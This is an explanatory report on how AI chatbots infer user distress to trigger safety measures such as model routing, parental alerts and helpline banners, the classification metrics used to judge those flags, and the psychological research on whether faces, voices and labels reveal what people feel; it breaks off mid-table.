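# How valid is machine-inferred user emotion as a basis for AI safety interventions?

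## What emotion inference is and which AI safeguards depend on it

Emotion inference is a machine's estimate of a person's emotional state from their words, voice, face or behaviour. Call centres have used it on callers' voices, and market researchers on viewers' faces. Since 2025, makers of AI chatbots have used it to scan conversations for signs that a user is in distress or at risk of suicide. When the system finds such signs, another model may take over the reply or a helpline number may appear. In some cases a human reviewer reads the conversation and alerts a relative. These safeguards help only if the machine is right often enough and its mistakes do not do too much harm.

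### One message, from input to action

Suppose someone types this to a chatbot: "I can't do this anymore. I just want it to be over." Alongside the model that writes the replies, the company runs a classifier, a smaller AI model that sorts text into categories. The classifier takes in the message, perhaps with earlier parts of the conversation, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for a category such as "possible suicide risk". Say the score is 0.62 (this number and those that follow are invented). The system acts if the score is above a threshold the company has chosen. If the threshold is 0.5, the message gets a distress flag, which triggers an intervention, either a change in the system's behaviour or an alert to a person. If the threshold is 0.7, the user gets an ordinary reply and isn't told that a classifier scored the message.

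The same two sentences could come from someone considering suicide, someone exhausted by a tax return, or a novelist trying out dialogue. A classifier that receives only those sentences has to give all three people the same score. Telling them apart requires context, and a chatbot often has very little.

### Emotions, disclosures and diagnoses

Felt emotion is what a person experiences, expressed emotion is what they show, and perceived emotion is what an observer thinks they feel. The three can differ within one message. The person with the tax return may feel mildly fed up and express despair for comic effect, while a stranger who reads the words perceives real despair. A machine has access only to the expression. Researchers describe all three either with categories, such as sadness or fear, or with two scales: valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to agitated. Distress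 has no single position on those scales, because panic combines low valence with high arousal, but a person who has quietly given up may show hardly any arousal.

A crisis disclosure is a statement that explicitly or implicitly indicates danger, such as suicidal intent. It is not an emotion. A person can describe a plan to end their life in a flat, practical tone, or write in anguish about a break-up without being in danger. A psychiatric diagnosis, by contrast, is a clinician's judgement that a person's symptoms meet the criteria for a disorder, usually over a period of time. Major depression requires symptoms lasting at least two weeks, so no single message could establish it.

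Companies often treat these categories as one, and so do some laws. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* groups psychosis and mania (symptoms), suicide and self-harm (a danger), and emotional reliance on AI (an attachment to a product) under one safety effort. Anthropic separates recognising distress from diagnosis more firmly. In its protocol on suicide and self-harm, it writes that its systems recognise "various expressions of distress" but that it does not intend its chatbot, Claude, to diagnose anyone. These distinctions matter for the evidence because a classifier that is good at finding suicidal statements may still be poor at telling who is sad.

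### How ChatGPT changes models

By September 2025, ChatGPT already had a router that chose between a quick chat model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send conversations with signs of "acute distress" to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI argued that reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests and had held up better against prompts written to defeat them.

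By the end of that month, the test was running with a broader trigger. In a reply to user complaints reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The router worked message by message, the switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. The Decoder noted that this trigger was much broader than the "acute distress" of the original announcement. A user planning a grandmother's funeral, for example, is discussing an emotional topic but may be calm.

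The model that receives distress conversations also changed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says that on 3 October the company updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise and support people in distress better. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), as of that month distress conversations went to GPT-5 Instant, a fast chat model, if the user had chosen the automatic setting or a non-reasoning model. OpenAI chose GPT-5 Instant for its speed. The original case for routing was that reasoning models are safer, but many of these messages no longer went to one.

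In May 2026 OpenAI also widened the input to include earlier conversations. A system that reads each conversation alone will miss the connection between a worrying hint in one and an innocent-looking request in another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes on earlier signs of risk that ChatGPT can use in later chats. A separate model writes them, OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and they cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. In OpenAI's own tests on long, simulated high-risk conversations, training the model to use earlier context improved safe responses by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a summary can carry over into later conversations.

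### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

Routing changes only what the user reads. Two other ChatGPT features can alert someone outside the conversation, but only after a human reviews the flag. OpenAI uses human reviewers because automated systems may pick up signals of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance" (*Our commitment to community safety*, 2026). The same document says OpenAI will contact the police about threats against other people if it judges the danger imminent and credible.

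OpenAI introduced parental alerts in September 2025 for teenagers whose accounts a parent has linked. The launch post, *Introducing parental controls*, describes a basic process that is still in use, with additions. Software flags a possible sign of self-harm, a small team of trained reviewers looks for signs of acute distress, and the parent is notified if they find any. Under the 2026 rules in *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, linking the accounts turns the alerts on by default, and they arrive by text message, email or push notification. Parents cannot read the chats. They are also notified if OpenAI bans the teenager's account over conversations about acts of violence, but that notice is triggered by a rule violation rather than an emotional state. In August 2026, OpenAI added notifications about eating disorders (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

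The alerts may not arrive when parents would expect them. The Youth AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the advocacy group Common Sense Media, set up more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and had testers write explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no alert came. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported in October 2026 that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations behind them, which suggested to the testers that the system gives more weight to accumulated history than to the severity of what a teenager writes. That reading is plausible, but the test can't show whether the classifier never flagged the messages or a reviewer dismissed the flags.

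Trusted Contact, the equivalent for adults, began on 7 May 2026. It is optional. As OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it, a user names one adult, who has a week to accept the invitation. If the monitoring software later flags a conversation as a serious concern about self-harm, several things happen in a fixed order:

1. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves.
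2. Trained reviewers read the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish in under an hour.
3. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message with the general reason and a request to check in. The message contains no chat details or transcripts.

The first step is unusual, because the user learns of the flag before anyone else acts on it. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the feature's help page, states that if a user sees no such warning, their conversation has not been sent for this review. It also includes a sample of the message to the contact, which warns that OpenAI's systems "may not reflect what [name] is feeling at this moment". That caveat is accurate, because the reviewers have judged what the user wrote about suicide, but the contact will naturally take the message as news about how the user is feeling.

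The feature also covers only people who enrolled in advance, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that setting it up may be hard for someone already in crisis. Staffing limits the speed of human review. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

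### Claude's helpline banner

Claude's safeguard is simpler, and no reviewer or relative takes part in it. A classifier scans conversations on Claude.ai, and when it finds a match, a banner appears listing crisis services for the user's region. The listings come from ThroughLine, an organisation that keeps a directory of helplines. The banner can also point to a five-minute safety plan from the nonprofit Koko, in which people write down their warning signs and whom they can turn to. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner comes from a detection system separate from Claude itself. Once shown, it does not reappear for about two hours. Users can dismiss the banner, and ignoring it has no consequences for their account.

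The classifier detects certain subjects as well as users in danger. In a post on user wellbeing, Anthropic writes that it also flags fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm, and Anthropic's protocol adds users who want advice on helping someone else in distress. The novelist with the line of dialogue may well get a banner, and by the company's own standard that would not be an error. Anthropic openly accepts that it would rather offer support nobody needs than miss someone who could use it. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a banner that a user can close with a click, but it would be a poor one for a message to a user's mother.

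### Products that respond to tone of voice

All of these safeguards work mainly from what people write or say. Speech emotion recognition, the estimation of emotion from recorded speech, can also use how a person sounds. Google, for example, sells a feature called Affective Dialog as an option in its Live API, which other companies use to build voice assistants. Google's *Configure Gemini capabilities* says that with the option on, the model tries to respond to the user's tone of voice and emotional expressions. The option works with an older audio model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not with the newer Gemini 3.8 Live. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* says it changes the model's "response style". Neither document mentions a helpline or an alert.

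OpenAI's current voice models also pick up more than words. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes models that listen and speak at the same time and use pauses, interruptions and changes in pace to decide when to talk. The voice safeguards that OpenAI described to reporters respond instead to potentially unsafe output. According to a company statement quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*, the system can steer the model, show safety messages or end the call. None of these accounts describes a crisis alert triggered by a shaky voice alone. As of December 2026, then, the consequential safeguards rely on language, and tone mostly shapes the conversation.

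### How to measure whether the flags are right

Researchers score a classifier by comparing its flags with an accepted answer for each message. If 50 of 1,000 hypothetical messages disclose a crisis, the base rate, or share of real cases, is 5%. On actual platforms it is far lower.

| | Real crisis | No crisis | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 890 | 900 |
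| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, which in this table is 40 out of 100, or 0.40. Recall is the share of real cases that the system flags, which is 40 out of 50, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the system does not flag, which is 890 out of 950, or about 0.94. A system can therefore have 94% specificity even though most of its flags are wrong. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT's teen mode missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the institute's testers thought were warranted. That amounts to a recall below 0.75 for the referrals in ChatGPT's replies, but it does not cover the parental alerts.

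Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 93% here. A system that never flagged anything would be useless but would reach 95%. Two other measures avoid this problem. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. It is 0.53 for the crisis messages and 0.96 for the others. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two scores, 0.75, so the rare category counts as much as the common one. The system that never flags anything has a macro-F1 of only 0.49. With seven emotions, researchers average seven F1 scores in the same way.

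Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). In the table, the flags and the accepted answers agree on 93% of messages. If the system had placed its 100 flags at random, the flags and answers would still have agreed on 86%, because most messages are neither flagged nor real cases. Kappa is therefore 0.07 ÷ 0.14, or 0.50, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The system that never flags scores 0. Researchers use kappa most often to compare two people who label the same material, which is a useful check on whether people agree enough for an answer to count as accepted.

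Calibration is a property of the model's scores before a threshold turns them into flags. If a model is well calibrated, about 62 of every 100 messages that score 0.62 are real cases. A company needs calibrated scores to know how likely a message at a given threshold is to be a real case. OpenAI's help pages on parental controls and Trusted Contact, and Anthropic's on the banner, don't give the thresholds or the precision and recall of the flags.

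### The chain from feeling to action

An intervention based on emotion inference depends on several claims and can fail if any of them is false. People's feelings must show in their words or voice. The training labels must record those feelings, not just an onlooker's guess at them. The model must reproduce the labels for people outside the training data, about equally well across languages and cultures. The threshold must keep false flags to a tolerable number even though real crises are rare, and the action that follows must leave people better off, including those flagged by mistake. The earlier claims concern construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. A high test score cannot establish construct validity because it shows only that the model's output matches the labels. Detecting a crisis disclosure depends on fewer claims. When someone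 writes that they plan to end their life tonight, the danger is explicit and the feeling behind it need not be inferred, although the classifier still has to distinguish the statement from a joke, a quotation or a scene in a novel.

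## Whether expressions reveal what people feel

The first claim in that chain is that people's feelings show outwardly. Psychologists have debated this for half a century, mostly for faces and less often for voices. None of the chatbot safeguards described so far analyzes faces, but research on faces is by far the largest test of whether outward signs reveal what people feel, and much the same arguments recur in the debate about voices.

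### Four accounts of emotional expression

Basic emotion theory, developed mostly by the American psychologist Paul Ekman, holds that certain emotions, usually listed as anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, evolved together with their own signals. Each emotion has a typical set of muscle movements, such as a furrowed brow, wide eyes and tightened lips for anger. The theory allows for variation, since people suppress what they feel, cultures have rules about what one may show, and a given expression may lack part of the pattern. But it predicts that the core pattern will appear across cultures and be distinctive enough to identify the emotion.

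By contrast, constructed emotion theory, associated with Lisa Feldman Barrett of Northeastern University, describes "anger" as a category of quite different episodes, each of which the brain assembles from the situation, the state of the body and the concepts a person has learned. An angry person might scowl, smile or go quiet. In this theory, that variety is part of anger itself, and there is no true signal underneath that politeness or culture could distort.

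Two other accounts lie between these. James Russell's dimensional account describes emotions by valence and arousal. On this account, an expression may show that someone is upset and agitated without showing whether they are angry or afraid. Klaus Scherer's appraisal theory begins with how a person evaluates an event: whether it is unexpected, whether it blocks a goal, and whether they can cope with it. In *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019) propose that each evaluation directly produces its own element of the expression, and that an observer infers the evaluations first and then the emotion. Neither account requires anger to have one fixed facial expression, but both predict regular links between expressions and something in the mind.

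The two main camps disagree less than their public arguments suggest. Dacher Keltner, a psychologist at Berkeley who works in Ekman's tradition, co-wrote a reply to Barrett in HuffPost arguing that Darwin had claimed universality only for a specific set of expressions. Keltner has also written, with a colleague, that no set of facial or vocal cues corresponds one-to-one with every experience of an emotion. According to Scientific American, researchers in the Ekman camp accept considerable variation, while the critics think expressions vary too much for there to be a standard one. The dispute is therefore about how much expressions vary, and why. Barrett's side may not be the majority. When Ekman surveyed 248 emotion researchers in 2014, 149 replied, and 80% of those saw compelling evidence for universal signals in the face or voice, though he did not ask about variability.

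### Three tests for reading a face

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence for what they call the common view, that an observer can read a person's emotion from their face. They applied three tests. Reliability is how consistently angry people scowl. Specificity is how rarely people scowl when they aren't angry, for instance when they are confused or concentrating. Generalisability is whether the results hold up in other experiments, in everyday life and in other cultures. (The preamble to the EU's AI Act later listed shortcomings under the same three names.)

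When people felt an emotion, they made the predicted facial expression more often than chance, but not by much. Most studies had not recorded how often the expression appears without the emotion, so its specificity was largely unknown. The strongest support for the common view that expressions reveal feelings came from studies in which people in industrialised countries matched a posed photograph to a word on a short list, and these findings did not generalise well.

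The fourth requirement is validity, which studies "almost never" address, according to the review. To test whether scowls express anger, a researcher must first know that the person is angry, and no instrument can establish that. When people are angry, their blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same. Patterns of brain activity that distinguish emotions in one study have not replicated in others. Researchers instead ask people how they feel, or assume that a snake, for example, frightens them, so even the best experiments compare a face with someone's judgement about a feeling.

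### How often feelings come with the predicted faces

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled the studies that had measured both emotion and facial expression. The full predicted expression accompanied the emotion in an average of about 13% of cases. Counting partial expressions raised the figure to 23%. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. How strongly people reported an emotion correlated with how strongly the predicted expression appeared, at an average of 0.30. Barrett and colleagues had relied on an earlier version of this work, which covered 47 studies and 3,599 people and found slightly higher averages.

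With figures this low, most scowls could occur when a person isn't angry. Suppose someone is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments and scowls in 23 of those 100, in line with the more generous figure. If they also scowl in 5% of the other 900 moments, that adds 45 scowls. Only 23 of the 68 scowls, about a third, would then occur with anger. The 5% is invented because most studies don't report how often people make the expression without feeling the emotion.

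Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) defended Ekman's view in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*. They accepted Durán and Fernández-Dols's numbers but disagreed with their conclusion, pointing out that the association is as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled effects in social and personality psychology. They also objected to some exclusions, such as leaving studies of amusement out of the main analysis of happiness. Including those studies would have made the association stronger.

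This refutes the claim that faces and feelings are unrelated, but it is less useful for diagnosing one person at one moment. A correlation of 0.30 accounts for 9% of the variation. Social psychologists can build a good theory on an effect of that size because they average over many people, but a safeguard depends on a judgment about a single user.

Posed expressions are much more uniform than spontaneous ones. In one experiment that Barrett and colleagues describe, students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States heard short scenarios ("You have been insulted, and you are very angry about it") and posed the face they thought they would make. The poses for anger, fear and surprise were fairly similar across the five countries, and closer to the textbook faces than people's spontaneous expressions are. One explanation is that people pose what they believe about emotion, and these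 beliefs are more uniform than their actual expressions. Poses vary more when the scenarios are more detailed. In the photographs analysed in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, actors working from detailed scenarios portrayed only three of 13 emotions (fear, happiness and surprise) with even moderate reliability and specificity.

### Why a link with context is not a link with feeling

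The largest body of evidence for shared expressions comes from online video. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (*Nature*, December 2020), Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used neural networks to look for 16 kinds of facial expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each kind had its own typical contexts, such as weddings or sporting competitions, and those associations were 70% preserved across 12 regions of the world. This pattern would be hard to explain if expressions were as loosely tied to circumstances as the strongest reading of Barrett's theory implies.

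But the researchers never measured what anyone in the videos felt. The network learned to label expressions from human ratings of 186,744 videos, according to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, and the raters were English speakers in India, according to ZME Science. In this report's terms, the study connects perceived emotion with visible context. Wedding guests may smile because they are happy, are expected to smile, or are having their picture taken. All three would produce the same correlation, but only the first involves the happiness that a machine would infer from the smile.

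Two field studies of judo fighters, which Barrett and colleagues cite, come close to separating these explanations. All the fighters had just won a match, so the context was the same. The researchers looked for the "Duchenne" smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes. Many psychologists have taken it as the mark of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners produced one in the first study, all while interacting with other people, and 25 of 119 did in the second. Engagement with the audience predicted the smile better than self-reported happiness did. Preschool children can also smile for social reasons. In experiments by Pamela Cole, children who unwrapped a broken pair of sunglasses smiled at the adult and said thank you, though their slumped shoulders suggested disappointment.

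In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), people in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 short videos and reported their emotions while a camera recorded their faces. Across 45,231 recorded reactions, facial movements predicted at least 12 distinct dimensions of what people said they felt. This is better evidence for Ekman's side than the 6 million videos, because it compares faces with reported experience. Faces evidently carry information about feelings, but the study also found massive differences between individuals, so how to read a face depends a good deal on the person.

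### Faces in other cultures

The founding evidence for universality came from Papua New Guinea in the 1960s, where Ekman asked Fore villagers to show how they would look in various situations, such as after the death of a child. The review *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, from February 2026, reports that American viewers recognised these expressions "with high accuracy". The figures in Barrett and colleagues' review are more mixed. Thirty-four American students watched recordings of nine villagers and chose from six emotion words, so guesses would be right about 17% of the time. The students picked the intended emotion 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger and 46% for disgust. Surprise, at 27%, and fear, at 18%, were not reliably better than guessing. These expressions were all posed, and in 2019 Barrett and colleagues could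 not find any systematic study of spontaneous facial movements in a small, remote society.

Studies of how people read faces have reached different results, partly because they draw on different populations. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) found little evidence of universal recognition among the Hadza of northern Tanzania. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read the wide-eyed gasp, which is supposed to show fear, as a threat. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024), by contrast, compared six countries and found 12 expressions that people in all six matched to the same emotion words, including those for anger, fear, joy and sadness. Several other expressions had close but inexact equivalents. The six countries have far more contact with one another than the Hadza have with any of them, and shared media may explain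 part of the agreement.

However, even modern industrialised societies differ. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*, another paper from February 2026, notes that people in East Asia often recognise the standard faces for fear, surprise, anger and disgust significantly less well than Westerners do. The paper, which is about the design of virtual characters, says that mounting evidence now challenges the claim that the six standard faces are universal.

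### Two studies of the same listeners

Studies of voices conflict in a similar way, and in one case researchers on both sides studied the Himba, semi-nomadic herders in northern Namibia. Those who took part lived in remote villages with very little exposure to Western culture. Sauter, Eisner and colleagues (2010), in *Cross-cultural recognition of basic emotions through nonverbal emotional vocalizations*, tested them with wordless sounds such as screams and laughs. Each listener heard a short story about an emotion and then chose which of two sounds fitted it. The researchers adapted the stories to local life. In the stories about pride in an achievement, the English character is offered a longed-for job and the Himba character kills a lion single-handed, according to Penn State's textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*.

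In one study, Himba listeners recognised British vocal sounds for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, and British listeners recognised the Himba ones. Listeners recognised sounds for a further set of emotions only when they came from their own culture. Basic emotion theory predicts this pattern, and Ekman co-wrote the study.

In 2014 Maria Gendron, Barrett and colleagues published their own study with Himba listeners, using nine Western sounds that included a growl, a sigh and a "woohoo". This time the listeners said what emotion they heard without being given a story or a list of options. *Hearing emotion in voices*, from the online notes to Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, reports that only laughter reached high agreement with the expected label, at around 80%. Himba listeners also tended to name a behaviour where Americans named a feeling. But they could generally tell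 a pleasant sound from an unpleasant one, as The American Scholar pointed out.

Both results can be right, because the tasks are different. A story supplies the concept, so the listener only has to pick which of two sounds fits it better. If the sounds are a sob and a cheer, knowing which is unpleasant is enough. A listener asked to name the emotion without a story has to get to the concept from the sound alone. A classifier with a fixed list of labels always has the easier task. It will output "angry", "sad", "happy" or "neutral" whether or not the speaker would describe the feeling that way.

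The results are less dramatic when many such studies are pooled. Laukka and Elfenbein's *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* combined 37 studies, with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. Listeners recognised a wide variety of emotions across cultures at better than chance, and did better still with voices from their own culture. An earlier meta-analysis, *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (2002), found the same advantage, which was smaller where groups had more contact. It also found that majority-group members judged minority members' emotions less accurately than minority members judged theirs, which is worrying if the majority supplies most of the judgements that a machine learns from.

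One explanation is that emotional expression has dialects, small regional differences in style that outsiders partly miss. This remains hard to check. *Vocal communication across cultures* notes that researchers have studied how people hear emotion in foreign voices but have done almost no work on how speakers in different cultures produce it. For faces, *Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception*, by Cong, Yurdum and colleagues, reports that the evidence for an own-culture advantage is good for posed expressions and unclear for spontaneous ones.

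### Acted and spontaneous speech

The sounds in the Himba studies were isolated and vivid, whereas people using a voice assistant mostly speak in ordinary sentences and aren't acting. Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger (2017), in *The Mirror to Our Soul?*, studied how much these differences matter. They gathered 1,877 recordings of single sentences, some posed and some spontaneous, in five European languages from 23 existing collections. Six people rated how emotional each recording sounded on a scale from 0 to 4, and the average was only 1.38. The team left 781 recordings out of the listening experiments because the raters heard so little emotion in them.

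The team then matched posed and spontaneous clips for intensity and asked 32 students how genuine the emotion sounded. Spontaneous clips scored 3.45 out of 4 and posed ones 2.66, so listeners could hear some difference. Measurements of pitch, loudness and timing showed what they might have been hearing. Spontaneous anger at low intensity was faster than acted anger, and acted happiness had a wider range of pitch than spontaneous happiness. Most of the 13 features measured did not show such differences for particular emotions, so actors exaggerate some features but otherwise express emotions much as spontaneous speakers do.

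Finally, 17 listeners sorted 60 spontaneous clips into eight emotions or "other". For many clips, the researchers did not know which emotion the speaker was supposed to be expressing, so they measured agreement between listeners instead of accuracy.

| Intensity of the clip | Listeners choosing the most popular answer | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|
| High | 72% | 0.43 |
| Medium | 58% | 0.33 |
| Low | 46% | 0.17 |

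Juslin and colleagues compare the 72% with a chance level of 11%, one option in nine. This comparison slightly overstates the agreement, because the measure is the share of listeners who chose the most popular answer, and 17 people choosing at random would average about 23%. Kappa, a better measure because it corrects for chance, shows moderate agreement about intense speech and very little about mild speech. The words may also have helped the listeners, who understood Swedish and English well, because the more intense clips contained more verbal clues to the emotion.

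The researchers say the pattern supports the view that strong emotions are more distinct from one another than weak ones, and that earlier studies missed this because they had recorded mostly mild speech. That reading is fair, but discouraging for products that listen to everyday conversation, where mild speech is the norm. Juslin's group later concluded that spontaneous everyday voices "convey discrete emotions to listeners", according to Uppsala University's *New article by Patrik Juslin et. al. in Emotion* (2020). This finding is about what listeners perceive. They can agree that a woman sounds angry when she is frightened, and an agreement score would not reveal the mistake.

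Laughs, sighs and similar sounds may convey more about emotion than sentences do. In *Posed and spontaneous nonverbal vocalizations of positive emotions*, Kamiloğlu and Sauter played such sounds to 201 listeners, who recognised 13 of 14 positive emotions at better than chance, all except being moved. Neither posed nor spontaneous sounds were consistently easier to recognise. These findings fit the Himba results, where a laugh was the only sound that nearly everybody understood.

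### What each account implies for a machine with only words or sound

Basic emotion theory provides the strongest argument for inferring emotion from voice. If the theory is right, intense fear or anger produces a recognisable pattern in the voice, and a model could learn it from enough good recordings, though the pattern would vary somewhat by region. The model should do worse with mild emotion and with people who are hiding what they feel. The theory gives much less support to systems that read text, because it concerns signals that evolved in faces, voices and bodies. It provides no particular reason to expect fear to produce a recognisable pattern in a typed sentence.

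On the dimensional account, a voice system should estimate how agitated or negative the speaker sounds without naming an emotion. This design is more cautious and fits the finding that Himba listeners could hear whether sounds were positive or negative even when they did not name the intended emotion. But a safeguard that measures agitation would miss quiet despair and could mistake excitement for panic.

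Under appraisal theory, what people say is more useful for inferring emotion than how they sound, because people often state their evaluations outright. Someone who says "They've moved the deadline again and there's nothing I can do about it" is describing a blocked goal and a belief that they can't cope, from which a model could reasonably infer frustration or hopelessness. But the model would be reasoning from the person's account of the situation, and a different person in the same situation might just be bored.

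If Barrett is right, a single message or a few seconds of audio is an especially poor basis for inferring emotion, because the inference depends on what had just happened, whom the person was addressing and how they usually express themselves. Barrett and colleagues warn technology companies that reading internal states from facial movements alone is incomplete at best, however sophisticated the algorithm. They recommend studying individuals in depth across many situations. A chatbot with access to months of someone's conversations comes closer to this than a shop camera does, but it still can't observe the person's surroundings or what happened before they started typing.

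Text has an advantage over facial expressions because users can state what they feel. When a user writes "I'm terrified", the machine has the person's own report, which is the kind of evidence researchers most often use to decide what their participants feel. People can misreport their feelings or lack the words for them, but a chatbot can ask about an unclear statement.

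## How training labels are made and what they measure

A classifier running in the background can't ask users how they feel, so it relies on examples that someone has already labelled. During training, the model predicts each example's label, and a program measures the error and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it. After enough rounds, the model reproduces the labels, whatever they record. If they record how a stranger would describe the speaker, the model predicts a stranger's description, even if the product presents it as the user's emotion.

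### Actors, onlookers and the people themselves

The labels come from three kinds of people. Actors are the most convenient source because researchers choose the emotion, and therefore the label, before recording. In RAVDESS, a widely used collection described in *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), performers speak set statements in eight emotional states, including calm and disgusted. A model that does well on these recordings can recognise acted anger, but it may not recognise real anger, since acted and spontaneous speech differ in some respects.

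Some acted collections also have listeners check the recordings. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) describes "gold" clips whose emotion the directors guaranteed was explicit and easy to identify. The project used these clips to test whether its annotators (the people who assign labels) were reliable. This is a sensible way to catch careless annotators, but it tests them only on performances that a director already found obvious.

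Most large datasets use third-party labels, which come from outside annotators. MSP-Podcast, which *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) describes as the largest speech emotion dataset, consists of short clips from English podcasts. At least five workers choose an emotion category for each clip and rate it on seven-point scales for valence, arousal and dominance (how in control the speaker sounds). The dataset stores the average of each rating. Clips without a clear majority category are labelled "mixed", and the study excluded both these and clips labelled "other". This makes the data cleaner but removes the cases that people find hardest.

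Labels for written text are made in much the same way. GoEmotions contains 58,011 Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people who could choose from 27 emotions or "neutral". *SHALA-LLM* (2026) reports that two more people labelled a comment if no two of the first annotators agreed on any label. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports that all annotators chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the comments.

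Only first-party labels, which come from the person who wrote or spoke the material, can test a claim about what that person felt or meant, but they are scarce and expensive. As a shortcut, *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) uses emotions that writers disclosed themselves. This yields 251 different emotion labels without any annotators, but it leaves out people who never name what they feel.

### Construct validity

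*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied to machine learning a distinction that social scientists have used for decades, between a construct and its measurement. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness. Researchers measure it through observable stand-ins, and each choice of stand-in rests on assumptions. The paper's clearest example is software that selects American patients for extra care. It was supposed to find the patients with the greatest needs, but it predicted the cost of their care instead. In one such system, Black patients made up only 18% of those selected. They had cost less in the past than other patients with the same needs, partly because they had less access to care, so better cost predictions would not have fixed the problem.

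Emotion classifiers are meant to measure what the user feels, but their training labels usually record what annotators perceive. Jacobs and Wallach call a measure reliable if similar inputs give similar results, and valid if the results mean what people take them to mean. They also warn that comparing one measure with another that hasn't been properly validated can give "a false sense of security". Testing an emotion classifier on fresh labels from the same kind of annotators carries this risk.

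Adding more annotators helps less than one might expect. When someone measures a person's height with a ruler, each reading is the true height plus an error. If the errors are random, the average of many readings approaches the true height. Men on dating sites, however, overstate their height more often than women do, and by more, so averaging their claims gives a precise but wrong answer. An annotator's rating can be written in the same way:

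*rating = what the speaker feels + the gap all onlookers share + this annotator's own error*

Averaging shrinks the last term towards zero but does not change the gap in the middle term, because every annotator hears the same brave voice or reads the same joke. A model trained on the averages also learns that gap.

### A perfect score that is wrong about the speaker

Suppose 1,000 people each leave a voice message and 100 of them are in distress. Annotators listen to all the messages and agree unanimously that 100 sound distressed, but only 40 of those come from people who are. The other 60 speakers in distress sound composed. A model then reproduces the annotators' labels without a single mistake. (All the counts are invented.)

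| | Speaker in distress | Speaker not in distress | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Annotators and model: distressed | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Annotators and model: not distressed | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The model's precision, recall and kappa are all 1 when measured against the annotators, but precision and recall fall to 0.40 and kappa to 0.33 when measured against the speakers. A developer who has only the annotators' labels can calculate only the first set of figures. Testing on those labels would count the model's decisions not to flag the 60 composed people in distress as correct, so it could not reveal that the model had missed them.

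### How well readers recover what writers meant

To measure this gap, researchers have to ask the writers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 recent social media posts from 123 people in the United States. Each writer ticked every emotion their post expressed from the 28 GoEmotions labels. Six other people labelled each post, three who shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three who differed on at least two of these. Five language models also labelled the posts. The researchers took a majority vote within each group and compared it with the writer's answer.

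| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1, 28 labels | Macro-F1, 7 broad groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| People like the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
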